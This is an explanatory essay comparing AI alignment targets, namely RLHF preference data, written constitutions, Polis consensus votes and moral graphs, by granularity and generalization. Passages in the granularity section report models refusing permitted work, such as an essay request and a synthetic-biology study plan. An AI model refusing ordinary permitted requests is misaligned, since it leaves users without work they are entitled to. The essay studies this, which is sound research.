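# Six Criteria for Judging an Alignment Target: Granularity, Generalization, Scale, Manipulation Resistance, Legitimacy and Auditability

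## The four kinds of alignment target and the six criteria

An alignment target is what developers train an AI model toward when they want it to behave well. A company that builds a chatbot first trains a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches the model to continue a passage but not how to answer a frightened teenager or an angry parent. A later stage, post-training, shapes the answers and requires some record of what a good answer looks like. That record can be human judgments about which of two answers is better, a page of written principles, or a list of statements that a sample of the public agrees on.

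*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target strictly, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function (a rule that scores the model's behavior), which training then tries to maximize. A file of comparisons is therefore a target, but "human values" in general is not. The paper came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, though Lowe did most of his work on it while at OpenAI.

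The paper objects that alignment research usually aims at operator intent, meaning that the model does what the person running it wants. It gives the example of a political campaign. A model may serve one party's wish to win votes and, under pressure from rival campaigns, produce persuasion so effective that it damages public debate for everybody. If intent is not enough, someone has to decide what else the model should answer to. The paper divides that work into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a target, and training a model on it. It covers the first two and leaves training for later.

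### What to train toward, and how to train

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, shows that the two questions can be separated in practice. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained two models with the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, settings, number of training steps and random seeds, but different written principles. One model got a constitution that Anthropic had already published, and the other got one drawn from a consultation of American adults. The two scored 72.4% and 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and 85.2% and 85.6% on school mathematics, so changing the principles made almost no difference to ability on these tests. But the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing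 was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

Developers can also train on the same set of comparisons with different algorithms, and a better algorithm brings the model closer to whatever the comparisons reward, good or bad. Researchers sometimes call choosing the right objective "outer alignment" and making sure the finished model pursues that objective "inner alignment". Klingefjord and colleagues place their work closest to outer alignment, but they think it also matters who chose the objective and by what process, even when the objective is a good one.

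### RLHF preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with the model writing two or more answers to the same prompt. A labeler, usually a paid contractor following the company's instructions, picks the best one, and the accumulated picks are the alignment target.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. It assigns each answer a single number, *r*. In the usual set-up, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the two numbers:

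P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labelers' actual picks. In the last step, reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. A more recent shortcut, DPO (direct preference optimization), skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly.

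A comparison records only that one labeler preferred response A to response B on one prompt. The reward model has to infer from many other comparisons whether A won because it was kinder, shorter or more accurate, and nobody writes that inference down.

### A constitution

A constitution, in this setting, is a short written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, the method that uses it, a language model does much of the labeler's job. Developers write each principle as an instruction of the form "Choose the response that is more X". The model under training produces pairs of answers to a set of prompts, many of them requests for something harmful. A language model reads each pair together with a principle and chooses one answer. These choices form a synthetic set of comparisons, and training then proceeds much as in RLHF. Developers can still use human labelers. In the experiment by Huang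 and colleagues, both models learned helpfulness from human feedback, and the constitution was used for the harmful prompts.

Anthropic's published constitution, which Huang and colleagues used as their baseline, drew on the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the working practices of content moderation teams and principles from other organizations. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, some of them repeated (the word "harmless" appears six times). The principles are applied independently and are not ranked, so when two of them point to different answers, the model has to choose between them. Huang and colleagues concede that they did not address this problem.

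### Polis-style consensus

Polis is an open-source web application for large consultations. Its makers first developed it in 2012, about a decade before Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used it to collect principles for an AI model. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Polis*. An organizer posts a broad question, often with a few "seed" statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, one at a time, and can add their own. There are no reply threads, so nobody can derail a discussion. In 2015 organizers in Taiwan ran a Polis consultation on regulating Uber. The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups wanted compulsory liability insurance for drivers.

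The software finds such groups from the votes alone, without information about age, party or region. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, and places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike sit close together. It then tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best.

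Each statement then gets a score. For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement:

P(group, statement) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme one. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate just as a disagreement does. The statement's score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus, and The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, explains it in *Group Informed Consensus*.

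Suppose 100 people from a large group and 50 from a small one vote on two statements. The first gets 98 agreements in the large group and 20 in the small one, and the second gets 75 and 38. The first has more agreements in total, 118 to 113, but it scores 0.97 × 0.40, or about 0.39, while the second scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A single small group united against a statement can therefore give it a low score. The Computational Democracy Project says the design is meant to work this way, to protect against a tyranny of the majority. It also warns that the score can change a good deal depending on how the software draws the groups. The number of groups matters too. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different consultations are hard to compare.

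Collective Constitutional AI, the project that produced the public's constitution in the experiment above, combined Polis with Constitutional AI. The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275. Polis identified two opinion groups. The team then took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the length of Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, or roughly 85% agreement in each group. The team acknowledges that there was no true reference point for the threshold.

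Three people then merged duplicate statements by hand, and the team reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The rest of the process is the same as in Constitutional AI. Polis adds a public source for the principles and a rule for choosing among them, but training still uses a constitution.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that a list like this contains values at all. They found "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" among the statements that Collective Constitutional AI presented as shared values. The first reads like a vague wish and the second like a policy, and two people who vote for the same sentence may mean different things by it. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value more narrowly, as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that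 is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and will also look for a place where the two of them can talk closely. Only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about.

Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), collects such criteria in an interview. A participant reads a difficult message that a user might send to ChatGPT and tells a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, how ChatGPT should respond. People tend to begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to when making such choices, or what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If these questions don't help, it asks for a story from their own life or about someone they admire. The interview is designed to identify "attentional policies", the things a person attends to when choosing, and the chatbot keeps those that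 the person regards as part of living well.

The result is a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of these policies. The card "Igniting Curiosity", from a question about a boy who will not do his homework, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and openings to guide a person toward their passions. Many participants produce nearly identical cards, so the software compares each new card with those already in the pool. If the language model, when prompted, classifies two cards as directing attention to exactly the same things, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits.

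The cards alone don't show which value should take priority. Rather than settle that by popularity, the method has people judge which of two values is *wiser* in a given context, where a context is a short phrase such as "When advising someone in distress". Value B is wiser than value A for a person if, having learned to choose by B, the person no longer needs A in that context, because B makes clear what was important about A or balances it with other concerns. People would give muddled answers if asked this without preparation, so GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards that might be related this way and writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one to the other. In the homework case, the person starts out wanting to instill discipline, realizes that the point all along was a sense of achievement, and comes to see curiosity as the better way to get there.

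Each participant reads three such stories, chosen for their closeness to the participant's own value, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an edge, an arrow from the first card to the second with the context attached. Many pairs get no arrow. For example, participants did not see a move from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment as a gain in wisdom, since it swaps one good thing for another. Participants can approve only arrows that GPT-4 proposed, so the model determines which questions reach the public, and the paper lists this susceptibility to model bias among its limitations.

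PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, then picks the winning card for each context. A card ranks high if arrows lead to it from cards that rank high themselves. In the standard form, where *N* is the number of cards and the factor 0.85 weakens influence a little at each step,

rank(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × the sum, over every card u with an arrow to v, of rank(u) / (number of arrows leaving u)

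In a graph of three cards with arrows from B to A and from A to D, the scores before rescaling are 0.05 for B, 0.0925 for A and about 0.129 for D. A and D each have one incoming arrow, but D scores higher because its arrow comes from A, which somebody else had judged wiser than B. A vote for A over B is in effect also partly a vote for D. This works only if wisdom is at least roughly transitive, an assumption that Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

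To turn the graph into an objective, a developer would identify the context of each message in a conversation, fetch the top card for that context, and have human annotators or a language model rate possible answers by how well they follow the card. The paper also suggests training a reward model on the ordering of the cards, and presents both methods as proposals that need further work.

### The 2023 case study

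The main evidence for the moral graph comes from one trial, which OpenAI funded through a grant program for democratic input to AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* lists the researchers as one of ten teams. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three contentious prompts. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he plays on his computer instead of doing his homework. The third asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

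The median participant took 15 minutes, and sessions used an average of about 35,000 language-model tokens, counting input and output. Participants then filled in a survey about the experience. For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis consultations with 300 Americans each, one repeating the question from Collective Constitutional AI and one using the abortion prompt.

The finished graph had 85 values, after merging, and 100 edges. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the trial from October 2023 under the method's first name, Democratic Fine-Tuning, reports 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider. It also gives a stricter rule for accepting an edge, requiring that most voters agree and that their responses vary little. The paper's 100 presumably reflects a later or looser count. The 500 participants cast three votes each, so at most about 1,500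 judgments were spread over all the candidate pairs.

No one trained a model on this graph. When the paper was written, the Meaning Alignment Institute was fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and could not yet tell whether users would prefer it. The institute released *WiseLLama-8B* in 2024, but that model learned from synthetic conversations in which a chain of prompts, rather than a panel of citizens, worked out what deserved attention. The trial therefore shows only how 500 Americans felt about the process and the graph it produced. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked.

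### The six criteria

The 2024 paper sorts its criteria into two groups of three, on the grounds that a target must steer a model well and remain politically viable.

On the steering side, a target is *fine-grained* if its values give meaningful guidance about how the model should behave. In the case study, this means it is clear which values apply in which circumstances and what behavior fits them. The paper's argument for this criterion is that people who become parents or doctors develop values special to that role, which no general rule would have given them, and that a model will take on all of these roles. A target is *generalizable* if its values transfer well to situations nobody considered when collecting them. Some of these will be situations no human has faced, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people.

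A *scalable* target should improve when slightly more people contribute to it, covering more contexts with more precision and wiser values. This criterion is the easiest of the six to misread, because in machine learning the word usually refers to larger models or more computing power. The paper's reason for including it is practical. If the public will accept a target only after mass participation, and mass participation makes the target worse, AI companies will not train on it.

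The first of the political criteria is that a target be *robust*, meaning that a resourceful third party should find it hard to influence. This definition covers bribery, threats and hacking, but the paper tests only resistance to persuasion, factions and slogans among well-meaning participants, and leaves malicious actors to later work. A target is *legitimate* if the people the model affects recognize and endorse the values in it. Borrowing from political theory, the paper divides legitimacy into two kinds. A process has input legitimacy when participants believe that the organizers consulted an appropriate group and counted its input properly. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. Finally, a target is *auditable* if people can explore and interpret it, which includes tracing how it came about. It should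 also be easy to find out which values were relevant to any particular answer the model gives.

The abstract says these criteria must be satisfied, which suggests pass marks. The introduction instead describes them "not as binary" but as lying on a continuous spectrum, since it is always possible to build a process with more legitimacy or better generalization. Only the second reading is usable, because the paper sets no thresholds. It also doesn't weight the criteria against each other, although they can conflict. The paper notes that a vote is easy to make fair and inclusive but gathers little detail, while court opinions are detailed but come from an elite. Anyone who finds one target more legitimate and another more granular will have to decide which criterion matters more in that case.

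### What exactly is under judgment

Before applying any of the six criteria, a judge has to decide whether they are assessing the data structure, the procedure that produced it, or a model trained on it. The literature shifts between these three, and a target with a single name can be judged differently depending on which is meant.

Anthropic's constitution and the public's are both sets of instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". A reader could compare their detail from the documents alone, but the difference in legitimacy lies almost entirely in how they were produced. Similarly, Klingefjord and colleagues call RLHF not very legitimate in practice, because a small set of contractors makes the comparisons under the direction of an even smaller set of employees, but they add that a company could run a more legitimate version. Their objection is to who does the labeling, so a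 different panel of labelers could answer it without changing the form of the data.

The gap between target and trained model can be just as wide. A constitution might say only "be wise", and a capable model might still respond very sensitively to context because it learned an idea of wisdom from its training text. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this could work, but they want the detail in the target itself because otherwise nobody could know which values the model had, or ensure they were the best available and not just the average of its training data. That is a reason to care about auditability, but someone who cares only about how the model behaves could reasonably accept a vague constitution.

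The table shows which object each criterion bears on. A dash means that examining the object alone would settle little.

| Criterion | Data structure | Procedure | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Guidance for a particular situation | – | – |
| Generalizable | Values that carry over to new situations | – | Sensible behavior in new situations |
| Scalable | – | Better targets from more participants | – |
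| Robust | – | Resistance to pressure on those who take part or run it | – |
| Legitimate | Contents that people endorse | Fair consultation of the right people | Behavior that people accept |
| Auditable | Parts that people can read and understand | A record of where each part came from | Answers that people can trace back to the target |

Scalability and robustness have a dash under the data structure because neither can be judged from a single finished target. Finding out whether more participants help requires building the target with two different numbers of participants and comparing the results. A set of comparisons looks the same whether or not somebody bribed the labelers.

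Evidence is thinnest in the last column. The 2023 trial provides none. Collective Constitutional AI did produce a working model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. They could show only that its behavior had shifted in a direction consistent with the document.

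## Granularity: whether the target gives guidance for a particular situation

An evaluator can use a single conversation to start checking whether a target is what Klingefjord and colleagues call fine-grained. The evaluator stops the conversation just before the model's next reply and writes down two or three replies that a sensible person might give. The evaluator then identifies which parts of the target apply to the choice, and which part takes priority if two of them support different replies. Finally, two people working separately use the target to choose one of the candidate replies, and the evaluator checks whether they chose the same one.

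That last step needs a baseline, because people often agree without any help. Nearly everyone would tell a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, with or without the target. So the readers should choose once without the target and once with it, and the target should get credit only for the agreement it adds. The test also doesn't measure whether the guidance is good. Even a terrible rule, such as refusing every medical question, would bring all readers to the same reply.

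### The Ritalin conversation

The 2024 paper compares values cards with constitutional principles on a single conversation. A parent writes that their son does not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. He hates how it makes him feel and is bored in school. The parent feels overwhelmed because his teachers get angry whenever he skips it.

GPT-4 answered using cards from the 2023 trial, while one of the authors played the parent. At each step the model wrote a short phrase describing the conversation's current context, matched it to the contexts in the moral graph, and fetched a winning card. It then reasoned about which lines of the card applied and wrote a reply. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was instructed to choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn.

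In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, Claude 2.1 declined to give an overwhelmed parent medical advice and suggested talking to the doctor and the teachers. In its last reply, it told the parent to stay hopeful and not to fear a second medical opinion. Klingefjord and colleagues pair the earlier replies with a principle against giving any impression of medical expertise, and the last reply with a principle that favors whichever response best supports "life, liberty, and personal security". They object that it is unclear whether these principles apply at those points, and what reply would be ideal if they did.

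Liberty and security give unclear guidance here, since the boy's liberty might favor letting him stop the drug and his security might favor keeping him on it. The medical principle is much clearer, and two readers would probably agree that it forbids suggesting a lower dose. But it doesn't help the model choose among the many replies that contain no medical advice, and that is the choice this parent needs the model to make well.

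A single conversation can show that GPT-4 can find a card for a given moment and use it, but not that the cards made the replies better. The two models differ, and GPT-4 was told to reason through its card while Claude 2.1 only had to pick a principle. The topic also suited the graph, because one of the three questions in the 2023 trial came from a parent whose son would not do his homework. The same people chose the topic, played the parent and judged the result. It is also unclear which constitution they used, because the main text names Anthropic's and the caption names the public's. A convincing comparison would give the same model each target in turn, over a few hundred conversations chosen by someone else, with raters who did not know which target produced which reply.

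The moral graph's design does give it an advantage over a list of principles, which has no contexts or rankings. But a language model still writes the context phrase and makes the match, so a model's judgment determines which part of the graph applies, much as Claude 2.1's judgment determined which principle applied. The graph also leaves some conflicting values unranked. Participants could not reconcile two values about 4% of the time, and in those cases the researchers left the conflict out and allowed the model discretion.

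The cards vary in detail. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the lines on them are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", but the card "Inspiring Discipline" includes the line "strategies for instilling discipline", which doesn't help a model choose a strategy. In one published interview, a woman opposed to abortion accepted a card called "Religious Adherence" on the condition that it apply only to fellow Christians. The card refers to the user's religious beliefs without specifying a religion. That may make it a better value for a chatbot, but the card leaves out the condition she insisted on.

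### Why consensus voting favors vague statements

A Polis consultation multiplies a statement's estimated support in each opinion group, so a statement does best when neither group minds it. Suppose two groups of 100 people all vote on two statements. The vague one, "The AI should care about parents and children", wins 90 agreements in each group. Its estimated support is 91/102 in both, and its score is

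(91/102) × (91/102) ≈ 0.80

The specific one, "If a child refuses a prescribed drug, the AI should back the doctor", wins 95 agreements in one group and 40 in the other:

(96/102) × (41/102) ≈ 0.38

The cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI was 0.723, so the vague statement would enter the constitution and the specific one would not, although two thirds of all voters agreed with the specific one. It would need 78 agreements in the group that gave it 40. Passes also lower the score, and someone who has never thought about children and prescriptions may well pass.

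Klingefjord and colleagues found this pattern in the public's constitution, where one of the top principles was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Two readers applying that principle to the Ritalin conversation would get no guidance from it.

The score penalizes division, and detail lowers it only by giving people more to disagree about. The Taiwanese consultation on Uber produced a quite specific point of agreement, compulsory insurance for drivers, but its question was much narrower than "help us pick rules for our AI chatbot", the wording Klingefjord and colleagues used when they repeated the consultation behind the public's constitution. An organizer who wants detail could run many small consultations, each on one kind of conversation, and record the topic alongside each winning statement. Klingefjord and colleagues' poll on the abortion question had that form, but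 they used it to compare how participants felt about the process, not to see whether the winning statements were more precise.

### Published constitutions in 2026

The 2024 paper criticized short, unranked lists of general principles, and that criticism fitted Anthropic's 2023 constitution, with its 95 ideas. Companies now publish more elaborate documents. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, and OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec release of 18 August 2026. That is not a short list, although the rules are counted a little differently from the 95 ideas.

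The Model Spec also has a procedure for conflicts between rules. OpenAI assigns each section one of five authority levels, and the rule at the higher level wins. From highest to lowest, Xie and colleagues counted 190 rules at the root level, 15 at system, 5 at developer, 87 at user and 108 at guideline. This chain of command doesn't settle conflicts between two rules at the same level, and about a third of the 81,810 possible pairs of rules are at the same level. Most of those pairs concern unrelated matters and will never apply in the same conversation. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the exceptions, worked examples and advice on trade-offs elsewhere in the document.

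Xie and colleagues looked for pairs where even that fails. They wrote each rule as a condition and a required behavior, attached the passages a reader needs to interpret it, and sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and level. Claude Opus 5 then went through each group five times. It could report an inconsistency only if it described a concrete situation where both rules applied, explained why no reply could satisfy both, and showed that the surrounding text did not resolve the matter. This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers accepted 5 of them:

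- A user wants comments added to some code, with only the code in return, and the code contains a syntax error. One rule requires the model to leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, and another requires code that runs.
- A local law requires the model to omit something and also forbids it to admit the omission. The model has to obey the law, and it has to tell users what it left out for legal reasons.
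- A user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. One rule calls for a clear statement that such violations of human rights are wrong, and another tells the model not to impose a point of view on creative work.
- A developer's program needs a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model should translate without comment, and it should also point out false premises.
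- A parent describes putting a child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

The last of these is weaker than the others. A rule that only allows reassurance does not require it, so a model that withholds reassurance breaks neither rule. The translation case is the most troubling, since language models routinely translate sentences for other software. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began discussing the five cases internally.

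Five is a minimum, because the search covered only pairs of rules at one level and relied on one model to find conflicts. When Xie and colleagues dropped the requirement to prove each conflict, the same model reported 221 inconsistencies, of which 3 were real. When they gave it the whole document and asked for contradictions, none of its reports held up. Most of the apparent conflicts disappeared once the reviewers considered an exception, an example or the order of authority, so much of the detail in the Model Spec serves its purpose. Xie and colleagues did not run their search on Anthropic's constitution, so their results don't show how it would fare.

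### Whether two readers agree

Two readers can draw different answers from a document that doesn't contradict itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing for this, with AI models as the readers. The team drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real use, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, someone about to address a board asks for a punchy paragraph, without any caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The team gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and rated how strongly each answer favored each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of some 300,000 scenarios.

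Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were each given the full text of the 2025 Model Spec and judged whether answers by five OpenAI models complied with it. Across 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

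In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the OpenAI model wrote one. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. Both are reasonable readings of a duty to be factual, and all three judges had the complete document.

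The figure of 0.42 probably overstates the trouble in ordinary use, since the team built these requests to force a conflict. It also has no baseline, because the three judges never rated the same answers without the Model Spec, so we can't tell how much of their agreement came from the document. The judges were also models from 2025, and newer models from rival companies may read a specification more alike. Xie and colleagues found a small sign of this when they replaced Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra in their own search and got similar findings.

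Zhang and colleagues also draw conclusions about the Model Spec from the behavior of the models trained on it, but this inference is weaker. In a random sample of their scenarios, all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec 1.1% of the time. In scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with one another, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues reason that five very different answers ought to include an acceptable one, so if all five fail, the Model Spec is probably impossible to follow in that scenario. Xie and colleagues reply that OpenAI updates its models and the Model Spec on different schedules, so a failure may come from the training. One of the examples supports this reply. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the Model Spec contains a close parallel, in which the model should write a tobacco company's business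 plan without raising moral concerns.

Something similar is true of the 2024 paper's claim that vague principles cause models to refuse requests that only sound harmful. Zhang and colleagues did find such refusals, including one where Claude 4 Opus turned down a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. But they trace that refusal to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to the model, and a more detailed constitution would not have switched the filter off.

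The study's most useful finding on granularity is that the Model Spec can give too little guidance even where it doesn't contradict itself. In one case, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges rated every answer compliant. The Model Spec separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones but gave no guidance on which acceptable answer was better, and training toward a target depends on that kind of ranking.

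So the 2024 complaint is now only partly true. At least at OpenAI, the list is no longer short, and it has an order of precedence that resolves many conflicts. The remaining problem is narrower and mostly concerns words such as "factual" and "objective", which careful readers interpret differently.

### Adding decided cases to principles

Courts have the same difficulty with general rules and deal with it by keeping a record of decided cases. In 2023 Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang proposed something similar for AI, and a team at the University of Washington developed the idea. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) describes how the approach works and compares it with theories of how judges decide cases.

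The researchers start with a small number of real cases, some from an online forum where people ask for legal advice. For each case, such as one about legal strategy for a mobile game company, they draft several possible replies, ranging from a warning that the question breaks the rules to a specific answer with facts. Legal experts say which reply they prefer and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the game's users are children. These factors become the "key dimensions" of the case. A language model then writes new versions of the case that vary one dimension at a time, such as the user's age, and members of the public judge the replies to each version.

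With such a collection, someone advising the Ritalin parent could look for the nearest decided case and see which reply people had approved. But it can be hard to tell which case is nearest. A boy who refuses Ritalin could be compared to a teenager who stops taking antidepressants or to a child who won't eat vegetables. Caputo takes this problem from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who pointed out that any two cases are alike and unlike in endless ways. The team relies on experts to say which similarities count. Caputo thinks this excludes everyone else's sense of what matters. Klingefjord and colleagues also object, because somebody has to decide in advance who the experts are.

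Caputo suggests combining the two methods. People in a Polis consultation would still vote on principles, but the software would also show them sample cases and ask how the principles they chose should apply. People who voted for different principles would sometimes pick the same reply. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason for it. If that happened often, it would ease the problem with consensus scores, because groups that split over a specific rule might still agree about a specific case. The idea is untested. When Caputo wrote his essay, the Washington team had not yet trained a model on its cases, and he says only experiments can show which combination works.

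There is indirect evidence that cases help. The Model Spec already includes worked examples, and when Xie and colleagues searched it for contradictions, these examples helped show that some apparent ones were not real. The situations in their paper could also be added as cases. For example, OpenAI could settle the translation problem by adding the sentence about Canberra and the reply it wants. That would cover bare translations for other software but not the slavery monologue, so OpenAI would have to keep adding cases.

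Caputo also wants principles about principles, for deciding which consideration gives way when two conflict. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: decisions should mainly follow majority opinion, but less so when basic rights are at stake. OpenAI's levels instead rank instructions by authority, so a user's wish gives way to a developer's, but this doesn't help when kindness and honesty conflict within the user level.

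### Leaving the detail to the model

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a capable model could fill in a vague target by itself, so none of this detail may be necessary. But they object that the model's values would then be hidden, and might be average or biased.

Some evidence suggests that a broad principle can guide a model in particular situations. Caputo reports a 2023 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful answers better than one trained with RLHF. More specific constitutions gave the developers better control over the behaviors those constitutions named. Kundu and colleagues conceded that their approach leaves the AI system to interpret "good for humanity", and that the result will depend on culture, language and era.

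The objection about hidden values, which belongs under auditability, also applies to some degree to detailed targets, since a model has to interpret those too. Using a single AI judge can hide the fact that a target is vague. Caputo notes that one model will probably apply a word like "fair" more consistently than a roomful of people, who differ in background and get tired. But that consistency comes from using one reader and doesn't show that the word is clear.

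The worry about getting average or biased values is more serious. Leaving gaps in the target would be reasonable if capable models all filled them in roughly the same sensible way, but Zhang and colleagues' stress tests found systematic differences between companies. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Some of these differences must be deliberate, since the companies train toward different targets. But the five OpenAI models were all supposed to follow the Model Spec, and they still strongly disagreed with one another in more than 26,000 of the scenarios the team collected. This suggests that when a developer leaves the details to the model, accidents of a particular training run determine them.

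### How fine-grained RLHF data are

RLHF preference data can be more specific than any written document. If the data include the Ritalin message, the labeler's choice is exact guidance for that message, but it comes without a reason, so a reader can't tell which other cases it covers. Suppose the next parent has a daughter who won't use her asthma inhaler. The data don't show whether the labeler preferred the earlier answer for its patience with the child or its deference to the doctor, and the guidance for the inhaler case depends heavily on which it was. The reward model will still score answers to the new message, based on whatever similarities it has learned.

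When labelers disagree, training pushes the model toward the answer the majority prefers. Suppose 60 out of 100 prefer an answer that urges patience and 40 prefer one that urges a call to the doctor. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the first answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The 40 may have been picturing a younger child or a more dangerous illness. If the prompt doesn't mention these things, the data can't distinguish the two situations, whereas a moral graph could in principle give each its own context.

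The vagueness of written principles also carries over into the data, because labelers follow a written policy. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a review of this research, notes that annotators have to arbitrate when specifications conflict or leave things open, which gives them a good deal of discretion over how answers rank. A company that tells its labelers to prefer the more helpful answer leaves "helpful" as undefined as a constitution would.

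Still, people can often recognize a helpful answer without being able to define one, and Caputo counts this as a major benefit of the method. It works best on the part of the self-defense example where the Model Spec gave no guidance. A labeler who sees a bare refusal next to a refusal with safety advice can pick the better one at once, and a few thousand such picks will train a reward model to do the same. But developers can't pay people to compare answers for every situation a model might face.

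## Generalization: whether the target guides behavior in situations nobody was asked about

Whoever builds a target can ask people about only some of the situations users will bring to the model. Klingefjord and colleagues want the values in a target to carry over to the rest as often as possible, but they accept that some situations may be so unusual that no value collected from people would help.

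Checking generalization involves two questions. The first is whether a value that people gave for one situation is also a good one for another, which a panel can judge by reading, before anyone trains a model. The second is whether a model trained on the target behaves well outside the situations it was trained on, which people can only find out by testing a trained model. The answers can differ. A card about patience with a worried parent might suit a worried dog owner just as well, while the trained model has learned to be patient only when a message mentions a child. A model can also handle a new situation sensibly because of its pre-training rather than the target.

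### The test in the 2023 trial

The moral graph trial tested generalization only for the cards. Each participant had already chosen one of three questions, about abortion, homework or the January 6 weapons. In an extra step, the researchers showed each participant a mix of cards written for all three questions and asked which were wise to apply to the one they had chosen. If the cards applied only to the questions they were written for, participants should have picked only those written for their own. When shown a card from their own question, they picked it 38.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for cards from the other questions.

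The two rates are almost identical, but the way the software chose the cards explains much of that. It first fetched the 12 cards that people had picked most often when they saw them, and the 12 newest. It then scored how close each card was in meaning to the participant's own card and kept the six closest. A participant who had written about curiosity in the homework question would therefore see the cards closest to curiosity, whichever question those cards came from, and would seldom see one about obeying religious teaching. As a result, participants never had the chance to reject many of the cards that would have seemed out of place.

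The finding applies only to cards that resemble what a participant already cares about. Among those cards, it makes no difference which question a card came from. This doesn't show that a card drawn at random from one question would suit another.

Five hundred people seeing six cards each makes at most 3,000 showings. If half of those were cards from the participant's own question, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a real gap of two or three points, but a gap that small would do little to undermine the method.

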